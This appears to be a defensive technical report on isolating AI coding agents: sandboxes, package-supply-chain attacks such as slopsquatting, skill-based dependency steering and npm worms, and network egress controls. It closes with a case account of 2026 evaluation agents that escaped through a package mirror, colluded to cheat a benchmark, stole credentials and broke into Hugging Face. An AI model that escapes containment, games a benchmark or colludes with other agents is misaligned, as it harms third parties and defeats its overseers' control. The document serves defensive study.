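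These choices suit the places where people normally use the agents. Aider, for example, relies on the user to select the files and review each change, which a programmer at a laptop can do, but a shared server usually has nobody watching each session. Codex CLI also gives the model a tool for requesting wider access during a session, so an operator needs to decide in advance who or what may grant it.

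Rombaut studied specific versions of open-source agents and excluded closed products such as Claude Code, so the defaults may differ in other products or may have changed since. An operator who moves one of these agents to a shared host should check what isolation it has and will probably need to add more.

### Limits on processor, memory and disk

Code can harm other users without reading their files by using up the machine's resources. An endless loop takes processor time from other sessions. If a program exhausts the host's memory, the kernel starts killing processes, which may belong to another customer. Large downloads can fill a shared disk, and a program that keeps starting copies of itself can prevent other users from starting new processes.

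All of these problems can occur without an attacker. Tan and colleagues traced unusually high processor use across their cluster to tmux, a program that manages terminal sessions. A gVisor fault had sent tmux into a loop that used 96.6 percent of a processor core in each agent's container.

Linux can prevent much of this with control groups (cgroups), which limit the processor time, memory and number of processes available to a container. Kubernetes applies processor and memory limits only if someone sets them. Disk space needs a separate quota. A microVM normally starts with fixed memory and a fixed number of virtual processors, but the operator still has to limit its disk and network use.

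Sandlock limits resource use without cgroups. Its supervisor counts the memory a program requests and ends the program if it exceeds a limit. It also caps the number of processes and slows a program down by repeatedly pausing it. Wang and Zheng consider this adequate for faulty code, but say cgroups are stronger against a program that deliberately tries to exhaust the kernel's memory.

Limiting a container's processors can cause errors. Tan and colleagues warn that Python tools may count all the host's processors even when the container is allowed only a few. A program may then start far more workers than it can run.

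Some work also happens outside the sandbox, where its limits don't apply. For example, every container on the host depends on containerd, and one of the containerd flaws from June 2026 let a malicious container image (the package of files a container starts from) exhaust that program's memory.

### Why each user needs a new sandbox

After a session, a sandbox may still contain the customer's spreadsheet, query results, installed packages and any passwords that tools have saved. NVIDIA warns that this material builds up in long-running sandboxes and makes them more valuable to an attacker. If the sandbox is reused for a different customer, that customer's code can read all of this without escaping the sandbox.

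The earlier customer's code can also affect the later customer. The background process in Park's demonstration, which replaced links in uploaded documents, would also replace links in the next customer's documents if it were still running. A malicious package from one session could also load in the next.

Destroying the sandbox is safer than cleaning it, because a cleaning script must cover every place where code could have left something. NVIDIA suggests either creating a new sandbox for each task or rebuilding it on a schedule, such as once a week for a virtual machine. A weekly rebuild may suit an engineer who has a machine to herself, but it wouldn't protect the sales vendor's customers, who may use the same sandbox minutes apart.

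The main drawback of a new sandbox is often the time needed to reinstall libraries. An operator can avoid most of this delay by including the common ones in the image.

Sandlock has a faster method, which loads a program once and then creates restricted copies that share its memory until they change it. On Wang and Zheng's computer, it created about 1,900 copies a second. Serving different customers with these copies is safe only if the original program has never held any customer's data.

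### What breakout tests show about the choice

*Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that capable models have broken out of misconfigured containers. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes an August 2026 test in which a model broke out of a conventional virtual machine, even after Dinaburg had updated the software.

The AISI results are weak evidence about whether models can escape a fully patched, well-configured container. The researchers had told the models to escape, every successful escape used a publicly known flaw, and no model solved the hardest scenarios. But larger models and models given more computation succeeded more often, so newer models may well do better.

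Dinaburg chose a model built for security work, told it to escape from a virtual machine and let it work for hours. He started the model outside the virtual machine and gave it a login to that machine. The host ran an older version of Debian Linux with protections against processor flaws turned off. The test therefore can't show how often an ordinary agent would escape from a virtual machine on a well-maintained host. It also used QEMU, a conventional virtual machine program that typically imitates many more devices than Firecracker does, so the result doesn't apply directly to microVMs.

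InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) says Firecracker provided some containment but vulnerabilities remained. This is too little information to estimate how long a microVM would contain such a model. Neither AISI nor Dinaburg reports a result for gVisor.

NVIDIA warns about trusted programs outside the sandbox that run an agent's files. This warning applies to every type of sandbox, because the files leave by a route the operator has provided. The sales vendor needs to let finished reports out, but its other programs should never run anything or load settings from the agent's folder.

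The vendor's realistic choices are to run each session in a new gVisor sandbox or a new microVM, on hosts that run nothing else. gVisor is easier to add to a cluster of rented virtual machines. NVIDIA prefers full virtualization and considers gVisor better than a shared kernel but potentially weaker than a virtual machine. If the vendor's agent uses a model as capable at attacks as the one in Dinaburg's test, giving each customer separate machines is safer.

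A company whose agent serves only its own engineers could reasonably accept ordinary containers if those engineers are already allowed to see one another's data. It would still have to keep production services off the hosts that run the containers and install kernel updates within days.

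## Controlling which packages the agent can install

A fully patched sandbox protects the host and the other customers, but not what is inside it. Any package the agent installs runs inside the sandbox, alongside the customer's spreadsheet and the database password. The operator therefore also has to decide whose code the agent may install.

Installing a plotting library takes six steps:

1. The model chooses a name, either from memory or from a project's setup instructions.
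2. The installer looks up the name in a package registry and picks a version, normally the newest.
3. The installer finds out which other packages the library needs and looks those up too. If a Python package comes as source, pip may have to download it and run its build program just to get this list.
4. The installer downloads the remaining files.
5. Install scripts run. For Python, this means building any source packages. For JavaScript, the standard installer, npm, ran scripts from every package by default until July 2026.
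6. The agent's program imports the library, which runs the library's code.

Another party's code can therefore start running before the installer has worked out what to install. With a wheel, none of that code runs until the package is imported. Either way, the choice of package name and registry has already determined whose code will run. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites an estimate that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

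### Names that models invent

A hallucinated package is one whose name a model has made up. Usually nobody has registered the name, so the install fails and the agent tries something else. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. In an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, an attacker prompts popular models, collects the package names they make up and publishes malware under those names.

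*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often models invent package names. Churilov put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, collected 199,840 answers in Python and JavaScript, and checked the package names against the live registries in November 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6 to 5.0 percent of package mentions were invented, and 2.2 to 3.4 percent of answers contained at least one invented name.

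All five models invented 104 of the same package names. These make up less than 5 percent of the 2,282 distinct invented names but about 42 percent of all mentions of invented names. An attacker who registers one of them can reach users of several companies' models. Attackers can't register all 104, because four belong to a namespace that an organisation controls. PyPI also told Churilov that its rules allowed only 41 names on an earlier version of the list to be registered.

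Churilov's test took its questions from an older study by Spracklen and colleagues, who tested 16 models in 2024. In that study, invented packages made up an average of 5.2 percent of package mentions for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open-source ones. The best commercial model in 2024, at 3.59 percent, did about as well as the best model in Churilov's test. Most of the improvement has been in open models. The one in Churilov's test, from DeepSeek, had a rate of 4.8 percent. Smaller open models may still do much worse.

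Churilov tested single answers, not agents that could search a registry or react to an error. The figures therefore measure how often a model proposes an invented package name. An agent might discard many of these names before installing anything.

Churilov found that someone had registered about 1 percent of the invented names within six months. If 3 percent of 10,000 answers contain an invented name, and the same 1 percent share applies to those 300 answers, roughly 3 of them name a package that now exists.

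Those three answers should not be counted as three infections, because an answer may mention a package that nobody installs, and a defender may have registered the name to keep attackers away. Of the 25 registered names, Churilov found a malware record for one and empty packages for two, and did not inspect the contents of the other 22.

The number of affected answers could also be higher than three. The 1 percent figure counts each name once, however often models repeat it. An attacker would register the popular names, and a single one could appear in far more than three answers. The rate is also higher for an agent that writes only Python, because 3.9 to 5.9 percent of the Python answers contained an invented package name. At least 23 of the names that models suggest had already hosted malware before the registries removed it.

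Churilov's list of shared invented names was accidentally public for six months, and outsiders registered names on it no faster than similar unpublished ones. This is only weak evidence that publishing such a list doesn't help attackers, because the comparison was small. It could have detected a rise in the registration rate from 1 percent to about 10 percent, but probably not a doubling.

An agent's ability to react to errors gives limited protection against malicious packages. The install fails with an error when the package name does not exist, which is harmless. If an attacker has registered that name, the install succeeds and the agent has no reason to stop.

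A program that checks whether each name exists has the same weakness. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) added a second check of details such as a package's number of maintainers. Half of the 179 suspicious mentions they found involved names that already existed on PyPI. That proportion probably overstates the danger, because 36 of those mentions were of `pil`, the name that correct programs use to import the image library Pillow. Still, an agent that sees an error about a missing `PIL` module might well run `pip install pil`, which would install whatever someone has published under that name.

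*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stops the model from writing an unlisted package name. Once the model starts a package name in an install command, PackMonitor blocks every token (a short piece of text) that could no longer lead to a name on a fixed list. In tests with five models, invented names fell to zero, and each answer took 0.05 to 0.3 seconds longer. The design guarantees that result, so the protection depends on which names are on the list. A copy of PyPI's full index would include any name that an attacker had already registered. The operator also needs control over how the model picks tokens, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't give.

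### Bad instructions in a project's own files

Agents often take package names from a project's setup instructions, which an attacker may be able to edit. Bagmar and Saraf planted bad instructions in ordinary-looking Python projects and asked coding agents to set the projects up. They tested nine combinations of model and harness, using Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor.

The agents caught obvious misspellings of package names in nearly every run, but plausible misspellings were harder to catch. With names like `azurecore`, which resembles the real `azure-core`, Cursor installed the wrong package in 28 of 30 runs. Agents installed a package under a wrong name in 91 runs, and in 68 of those they pointed out the problem only after installation, when an install script could already have run.

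They were much worse at noticing an untrusted source. pip can search a second package index alongside PyPI, and many companies use this feature for internal packages. When both indexes offer the same package, pip installs the higher version. Whoever runs the second index can therefore replace any package by publishing a copy with a very high version number.

In one test by Bagmar and Saraf, the instructions pointed to a second package index on the local machine. Claude Opus 4.8 caught the problem in all ten runs with Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 runs on the same project with Copilot CLI. When the index was at an outside web address, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern, catching the attack in every run with Copilot CLI and in none with Claude Code. An operator who tests a model in one harness therefore learns little about how it will behave in another.

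All nine combinations also installed versions with published security flaws in every run. The models often had information about these flaws but did not use it during setup. When Bagmar and Saraf told Sonnet to check versions against known flaws, it refused in all 10 runs of one such test, up from 2 of 10. More general security instructions, which mentioned names and sources, had no effect on this problem in the Codex models. Bagmar and Saraf report that an ordinary program that checks the name, source and version before each install closes most of these gaps. This check does not rely on the model to detect problems, though newer models may detect more of them.

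### Mini Shai-Hulud and compromised packages

An agent that requests the correct package name from the right registry can still install malware if an attacker has taken over the package. In 2026, a worm (self-spreading malware) called Mini Shai-Hulud compromised hundreds of npm packages. It descended from a worm that appeared in September 2025.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a worm that spreads through npm packages. When the worm runs on a developer's computer or a build server, it searches for credentials that can publish to npm. It downloads the packages those credentials control, adds itself and an install script to each one, raises the version number and publishes the result. When someone installs one of these packages, the worm runs on their machine and repeats the process.

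The table shows the main waves. The figures up to June come from Unit 42, and those for August come from Sonatype's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack*.

| Start (2026) | Where the wave began | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| **29 April** | Development tools from SAP | 4 packages |
| **11 May** | TanStack, a family of web libraries | 373 versions of 169 npm packages, plus some on PyPI |
| **19 May** | AntV, a family of charting libraries | 639 versions of 323 packages |
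| **1 June** | Red Hat cloud libraries | At least 32 packages |
| **4 August** | Keyv and Cacheable, two data-storage libraries | 2,225 versions |

Someone published the worm's source code on 12 May, so different attackers may have launched the later waves. The June malware was a variant called Miasma.

Published totals differ partly because some sources count packages and others count versions, and one package can have several malicious versions. This accounts for the differences in the 19 May figures. VPN Central's *Over 600 npm package versions hit in Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* gives the same 639 versions and 323 packages, and credits the security company Socket. For 11 May, some reports give 84 malicious files in 42 packages, but that count covers only TanStack's own packages in the first six minutes.

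The August totals are harder to reconcile. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, calls the same wave ChainDrop and counts just over 400 packages. Antipov (2026), in *Червь Shai-Hulud добрался до npm*, later gave 444. GitGuardian (2026) reported more than 800, and TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives the highest figure. Timing can't fully explain the differences, since Muncaster and TechRadar published on the same day. It seems safe to say that the wave hit at least 400 packages. The two billion monthly installs are the packages' normal traffic, not the number of people who received the malware.

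An agent can install this worm without making a mistake. In the AntV wave, the attackers published all 639 infected versions in about an hour and gave them higher version numbers than the latest genuine releases. An agent that installed an AntV charting library during that time without specifying a version would probably have got an infected one. Using a new sandbox for each session can increase this risk, because each sandbox may install the newest version again.

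Unit 42 reports that the worm also collects data other than npm credentials, including cloud credentials, Kubernetes service account credentials, database connection details, the contents of password managers and all environment variables. An infected charting library could therefore steal both credentials in the sales vendor's container.

A build server may be a more valuable target. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) reports the experience of Sygnia, a company that helps victims recover. One build server may hold credentials for source code, cloud services and production, so the Shai-Hulud worm can reach all of them without breaking into another machine. Some victims also used their own infected packages internally, and reinstalling those packages on a cleaned system could infect it again. A package mirror creates the same danger if it keeps a malicious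 version after npm has deleted the original.

Coding agents are also a target. The April version stole configuration files for Claude and for the services that agents connect to. It added files to the victim's code repositories, including a settings file for Claude Code and a copy of itself in the same folder. Such settings can contain hooks, which run commands automatically, so opening the repository with an agent could start the worm again. The attackers labelled these changes as routine dependency updates by Claude. On a team whose agents make many such updates, a reviewer could easily let them through.

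The May version installed a background program that checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still worked, and deleted the user's home directory if it didn't. Sonatype therefore advises victims to remove the malware before revoking any credentials.

### Why valid provenance records didn't help

Many packages carry a provenance record, a signed statement of which automated pipeline built them. Operators can use this record to reject a package that an attacker built on another machine. The malicious packages in the TanStack wave passed this check because the attackers used TanStack's own pipeline.

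The attackers first proposed a change to the project from their own copy of its code. An automated check ran code from that copy and let it write to a cache, which stores files to speed up later builds. About eight hours later, a maintainer made an ordinary change, which started the release pipeline. The pipeline loaded the altered cache, and the attackers' program read a publishing token from the pipeline's memory and used it to release the infected packages.

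The provenance records for these packages were valid and correctly showed that TanStack's pipeline had produced them, but couldn't show that someone had tampered with the pipeline. The Red Hat packages in June had valid records for a similar reason, after attackers took over an employee's GitHub account.

Malware scanning by the registry also has gaps. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that the security company Aikido found a worm payload in four new npm releases in September, even though researchers had already documented it. By October, Trent (2026) was describing such worms as ordinary in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*.

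### Skills that steer an agent toward a package

Agents load skills as trusted guidance for later tasks, so an attacker can write a skill that recommends their package instead of waiting for a model to invent a package name they can exploit. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) call this dependency steering in *Trust Me, Import This*. They measured how often the attacker's package appeared in a model's imports, install commands or dependency files when the user had made an ordinary coding request.

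Simply recommending the package in the skill worked for 7 percent of requests with Llama-3.1-8B and 88 percent with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The rates rose to 79 and 100 percent after the researchers had another model rewrite the added text over several rounds, often in the style of a company security rule, and reuse the approaches that worked best. These requests were synthetic and concerned popular Python packages. On questions from Stack Overflow, the rewritten skills succeeded in 21 to 72 percent of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions.

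Scanners for malicious skills mostly missed the attack. Two of three pattern-matching tools found nothing, and the third rated the skills as low risk. Only one of four tools based on language models or similar methods raised an alarm. SandyClaw, which runs each skill in a sandbox and monitors its behavior, flagged every skill. The researchers then revised a skill based on the successful tools' explanations. The language-model tool no longer flagged it, and SandyClaw lowered its verdict from malicious to suspicious. The revised skill still worked for 66 percent of requests.

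The study covered five fairly small open models and did not follow the attack through to an install. Large commercial models may resist the attack better, though within the Qwen family the largest model was the easiest to steer. The attack failed completely when the package's name was removed from the skill or heavily disguised, so an operator can look for unfamiliar package names in a skill before enabling it. Restricting what the agent can install is a more reliable defence, because it makes the skill's recommendations matter less.

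### Comparing the controls

Each of the usual controls acts at a different step of the install, and each leaves some of these attacks open.

| Control | What it stops | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pinned versions with hashes** | New malicious releases and altered files | Malware in a pinned version | Someone must update the pins, including for security fixes |
| **Approved list** | Invented names, lookalikes and most steering | A malicious release of an approved package | Someone must review packages and everything they depend on |
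| **Waiting period** | Malicious releases that someone discovers quickly | Malware that stays unnoticed, or that has been waiting under an invented name | Updates arrive late |
| **No install scripts** | Code that runs during the install | Code that runs when a program uses the package | Some packages won't build |
| **Prebuilt image** | All installs during a session | Malware in the image itself | Tasks that need other libraries fail |

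A pin names the exact version to install. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match it. Together they would have kept existing projects from moving to an infected release, and they also stop a second index from supplying a different file. But the agent must not be able to write the pins. If it can add a new package and record that package's hash, the hash only ensures that everyone installs the same file, even if that file is malicious. An old pin can also select a version with known security flaws, which agents installed in all of Bagmar and Saraf's runs.

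An approved list of packages is the strongest control against bad package names, because an invented name won't be on it. The list also needs to cover dependencies, which take most of the work. It works best when a package mirror enforces it and direct access to the public registries is blocked, because the model can fail to follow an instruction and the agent may be able to change a setting inside the sandbox.

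The waiting period relies on other people to find the malware first. Unit 42 recommends waiting 24 to 72 hours and says the registry removes most malicious packages within that time. The timing of known attacks fits this. In April, a malicious version of the command-line tool for the password manager Bitwarden was available for about an hour and a half, and in the August wave, attackers published their packages over about 15 hours. But a three-day wait doesn't protect against a package name that an attacker registered months ago.

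Some tools now delay new package versions. According to Robert, a technical blogger, the JavaScript installer pnpm has waited 24 hours by default since April 2026, while npm offers a delay but leaves it off by default. GitHub's update service, Dependabot, waits three days before it proposes a new version. GitHub exempts security updates, which avoids the main drawback of waiting but requires a reliable way to tell which updates are urgent.

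Install scripts became less dangerous in July 2026. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) confirms the release of npm version 12, which no longer runs scripts from dependencies unless the user allows them. According to an earlier GitHub notice (2026), the change also covers packages that trigger a build without declaring a script. Corgea reports that attackers had used this method to hide from reviewers. Version 12 also refuses packages from Git repositories and web addresses by default. The new defaults would have blocked both the Git download that the infected TanStack packages used to fetch the worm and the install scripts that most other infected packages used.

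npm's restrictions on install scripts didn't stop the August wave of attacks, which used these scripts about four weeks after the release. Many machines were presumably still running older versions. Operators should check which version of npm the agent's sandbox contains, since images often include old tools. npm also saves its list of approved scripts in a project file, `package.json`, so an agent that can edit this file could approve scripts itself. For Python, setting pip to accept only wheels has a similar effect.

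Blocking install scripts protects an agent less than it protects a build server, because an agent soon loads most of what it installs. Besides running malware from an install script, the fake Bitwarden tool registered it under the tool's usual command, so the malware would run when someone typed that command, even if install scripts were blocked.

With a prebuilt image, the operator installs every package before any customer data is present. The operator can build the image on a machine with few credentials, test it and keep using the same copy. Malware in the image would still reach every session that uses it, so the build also needs pinned versions, hash checks and a waiting period.

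This approach suits the sales vendor, whose agent mostly needs a few common data and charting libraries. The vendor can avoid installing any packages during sessions and have a person review requests for missing libraries before building the next image. The approach is less suited to open-ended work, such as the chemistry tasks that Cheng and colleagues ran.

An agent for a company's own engineers may need to install libraries as it works. The operator can let it install from a mirror that offers only approved packages, hides releases from the past three days and supplies prebuilt wheels instead of source. The agent then depends on the mirror, and code in the sandbox might use the mirror as a way out.

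## Restricting outbound connections and shared internal services

Code without internet access may still be able to contact a package mirror that is connected to the internet. To control where generated code can send data, an operator has to restrict the outbound connections of both the sandbox and every service it is allowed to use.

A strong sandbox doesn't remove the need to restrict outbound connections. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* explains that a program with unrestricted outbound access doesn't need to escape its microVM, because it can already send everything it can read over the network. Vercel has an interest in this argument because it sells sandboxes with network controls, but the argument clearly applies to the sales vendor. Default settings may not restrict access either. Vercel's own sandboxes have unrestricted internet access until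 the operator sets a policy.

### Limiting the sandbox's own connections

The simplest policy is to block all network access from the sandbox. The harness copies the spreadsheet in before the program starts and collects the chart when it finishes. The model runs elsewhere and exchanges text with the harness, so the sandbox doesn't need a connection to it. The policy must also block DNS lookups, because BeyondTrust used them to get data out of Amazon's isolated mode. Vercel's strictest mode blocks them along with all other traffic. The sales vendor could work this way if its image already contained the charting libraries and the harness fetched the figures. The policy doesn't suit an agent that has to install software or query a live service as it works.

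With an address allowlist, the kernel or a firewall checks the IP address and port of each new connection against a list of permitted ones. This works for any kind of traffic and needs no decryption, but cloud services often change their addresses, and many sites may share one. Vercel supports address rules only as a fallback for older systems and those that don't use TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS.

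Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock to look up each permitted hostname once, when the sandbox starts, and allow connections only to the addresses it finds. An attacker who later changes where a name points can't redirect the program. However, the list of permitted hostnames can't include wildcards, such as every name under one domain, and a long session may lose contact with a service whose address changes.

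An allowlist of hostnames keeps working when a service changes its IP address. A program opening an encrypted connection normally sends the site's name before encryption starts, and the firewall reads that name. Vercel warns that the list controls only the name sent, not which application behind it handles the request. Wildcards weaken the list further, because an entry that covers every site on a hosting platform also covers any site an attacker opens there.

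A proxy, which is a server that makes requests for other programs, can check whether a request reads or changes something and which part of the service it concerns. An operator could then let the agent read sales reports but not upload files. HTTPS normally hides these details, so the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, and the sandbox has to trust certificates that the proxy issues. Cloudflare (2026) creates a separate signing key for each sandbox and keeps it outside the sandbox, where generated code can't read it.

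Some products inspect HTTPS requests only if the operator configures them to. Sandlock leaves HTTPS inspection off by default, and Vercel's firewall decrypts traffic only for domains with rules that require it. Inspection can also stop some software from working because the software rejects the proxy's certificate.

A proxy can also add a credential to a request after it leaves the sandbox, as Vercel describes. The code can then use the service but can't copy the credential. In the system from E2B, another sandbox provider, a rule that adds a credential doesn't by itself permit the connection, and the proxy doesn't add credentials to unencrypted requests.

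The remaining option is a store of prefetched content. The operator downloads web pages, packages or data in advance, and the agent reads only the copies. The copies may be out of date, and the agent can't get anything the operator didn't include, but no request from the sandbox causes a request to the outside. An operator can easily lose this property, because many caches act as proxies and fetch missing items on demand.

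A bug can defeat any of these controls. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* reports that a sandbox tool from Anthropic did not properly enforce its network limits when the policy listed no permitted domains. An operator who left the list empty to block everything could have ended up with an open connection. Anthropic fixed this in version 0.0.16. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported in October that a filtering flaw in Vercel Sandbox could let code send data outside approved networks, and that Vercel had told the researchers it needed time to find a patch.

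### What a permitted connection allows

Allowing a program to contact a service also allows it to send that service data. Even a read-only request contains text the program chose, such as the name of the item it wants, so a program that is barred from uploading files can still send information in the names it requests.

Limiting the number of requests a program can send protects large collections of data much better than it protects credentials. Suppose the program can put 200 characters of its choosing in each request. Sending a customer's sales table of one million characters would take 5,000 requests, which the limit could stop, but a 40-character password would fit in the first request.

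The risk of allowing connections to a service depends on who can read the data sent there. An attacker gains little from sending data to the vendor's own sales database, but can have an account on a public platform and read the data there. Cloudflare's example allowlist includes github.com, where anyone can create a repository. Generated code that carried an attacker's GitHub credential could upload a customer's figures to the attacker's repository without being blocked by the allowlist.

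An allowed service may also be able to reach systems that the agent can't reach directly. The firewall around the sandbox covers only the connection to the approved internal machine. If that machine then contacts another system, it uses its own identity and follows its own network rules. The vendor's report service, which fetches linked images, is one example.

If the sandbox can reach the mirror and the mirror can reach the whole internet, the sandbox may be able to reach the whole internet through an intended feature of the mirror or a flaw in it. Breaking either connection closes this path. The mirror's internet access is often easier to restrict, because few internal services need to contact more than a handful of outside systems.

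Sharing a service among many workloads adds to the risk, especially if they also share a credential. The service then can't distinguish their sessions, and the operator can't revoke one workload's access without cutting off the rest.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test environment reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a package mirror. They then used exposed credentials and further flaws to enter production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

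OpenAI's August technical report describes agents working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find flaws in software and write working attacks. Each run had its own container with no direct internet access. The containers installed software from an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package mirror. Some other workloads could also use WebCache, a service that provided web content under central controls.

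Apart from the nature of the tasks, much of this setup was ordinary, and many companies would also give a coding agent a package mirror. But the mirror could open outside connections that the containers could not. OpenAI had also given many workloads the same Artifactory credential, so agents in separate containers had the same rights on one shared service and could exchange information through it.

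The agents were apparently trying to cheat on a benchmark. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's investigators, who believe that the agent inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions and tried to steal them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a review by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The review found that about 1,200 agents helped one another cheat between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

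### From the first alert to containment

OpenAI had signs of trouble before July. Agents in training runs had reached the internet through the mirror by 26 May, and an internal team noticed disallowed internet access around that time.

On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks machines for services that accept connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the mirror to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, and the agents remained active on the mirror for another week.

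Late on 4 July, the volume of this activity made the mirror unavailable. While restoring it the next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control. OpenAI took the mirror offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July it had started a rebuilt copy, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths it knew about and limited the kinds of request agents could send. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

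Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. OpenAI had fixed one flaw in the mirror, but the mirror had others and still connected the containers to the outside.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues instead that the speed of repairs is now the leading factor in security, and praises OpenAI for running a fully patched system within two days of the first security event. Fast repairs help, but the agents found another unknown flaw within about a day of resuming work, and no vendor can patch a flaw before someone reports it. Disconnecting the mirror from the internet would have protected against both flaws.

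The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the incident had affected its own data.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, about unusual use of the mirror's identities. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's credential store, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool.

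On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation, which connected the two cases. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running and cut outbound access for every workload in that environment.

By then, the June alert was more than three weeks old and the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week. Responders had used the June alert to find the right run and service, so the main failure was the decision to let the run continue. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says its incident response leaders did not yet know how significant the communication between agents was. All three alerts came on a weekend, though OpenAI doesn't say whether this affected its decisions.

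### The damage

At Hugging Face, agents ran their own code on 41 production workers that process datasets, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, source code and internal messaging.

Hugging Face identified five customer datasets that the agents had accessed, all apparently connected with the benchmark. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns against treating that number as the full extent of the intrusion, because it covers only customer content. The article also explains that published durations differ because the campaign lasted about four and a half days in total, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems.

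Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company checked its published software and found it clean. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes a Hugging Face employee who said the agent made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the result. Most of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed.

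According to Forlini, OpenAI confirmed that its models had also broken into four accounts on four public services. One case involved a customer's application running on Modal, a cloud computing company. Hugging Face later clarified that the agents had entered only that application, correcting early reports suggesting that they had broken into Modal itself.

Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator rights over a Kubernetes cluster. They also replaced a trusted container image in the mirror with their own, which other workloads could have run. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload used the replacement, and reports no effect on customer data or products.

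### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first addressed the parts that had failed by requiring microVMs for all workloads in the research environment and removing Artifactory from it. Its technical report also describes a broader, longer plan. Technical controls now block high-risk workloads from all internet access, including through other services, and allow them to use only a cached service for specific tasks. Separate firewalls outside the sandbox enforce these rules, and further controls should prevent a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

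OpenAI also changed its response procedure. Staff now have 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't. Under that rule, the run behind the 27 June alert would probably have stopped the same day. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That judgement was made in hindsight, and staff would still have had to act on the alert.

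The new environment also had problems. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. The monitoring worked this time, but the error shows how easily a change in settings can restore access that had been blocked.

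In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described an offline environment that the company had tested by having its strongest models attack it. The models escaped hardened virtual machines and found new paths to the internet. These results give little reason to rely on any single barrier.

EconoTimes reported on 18 November that OpenAI was training models without live internet access and had a system that automatically paused work if a model reached the internet. The company can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. That figure doesn't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act, which took up most of the delay in July. On the same day, EconoTimes reported that California had sued OpenAI over what the state says were at least 80 escapes from test environments, and was asking a court to require safeguards.

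### How far the case carries over

The incident is a poor guide to how often an ordinary agent would attack a mirror. Most of the activity came from an internal prototype model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The tasks called for attacks on software, and OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block such work. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. JFrog puts the computing time behind the events at 3 million GPU hours, far more than a sales report would take.

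GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released OpenAI model, also took part, but with reduced safeguards. Greenblatt attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to it.

OpenAI later tested how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. With the instructions and harness from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the model did this less than 1 percent as often as with the lighter instructions OpenAI uses for research. OpenAI also tested a feature in which a second model reviews actions that need extra permission, and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

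These results are encouraging but preliminary, and OpenAI doesn't give the original rate. If 10 percent of runs attacked outside systems under research conditions, fewer than one in 1,000 would do so with the production setup, but a vendor with 10,000 sessions a day could still see several attempts daily. Ordinary work should produce far fewer, because it gives an agent less reason to look for a way out. METR and Redwood Research did not examine the safeguards, so the only evidence for the improvement is from OpenAI.

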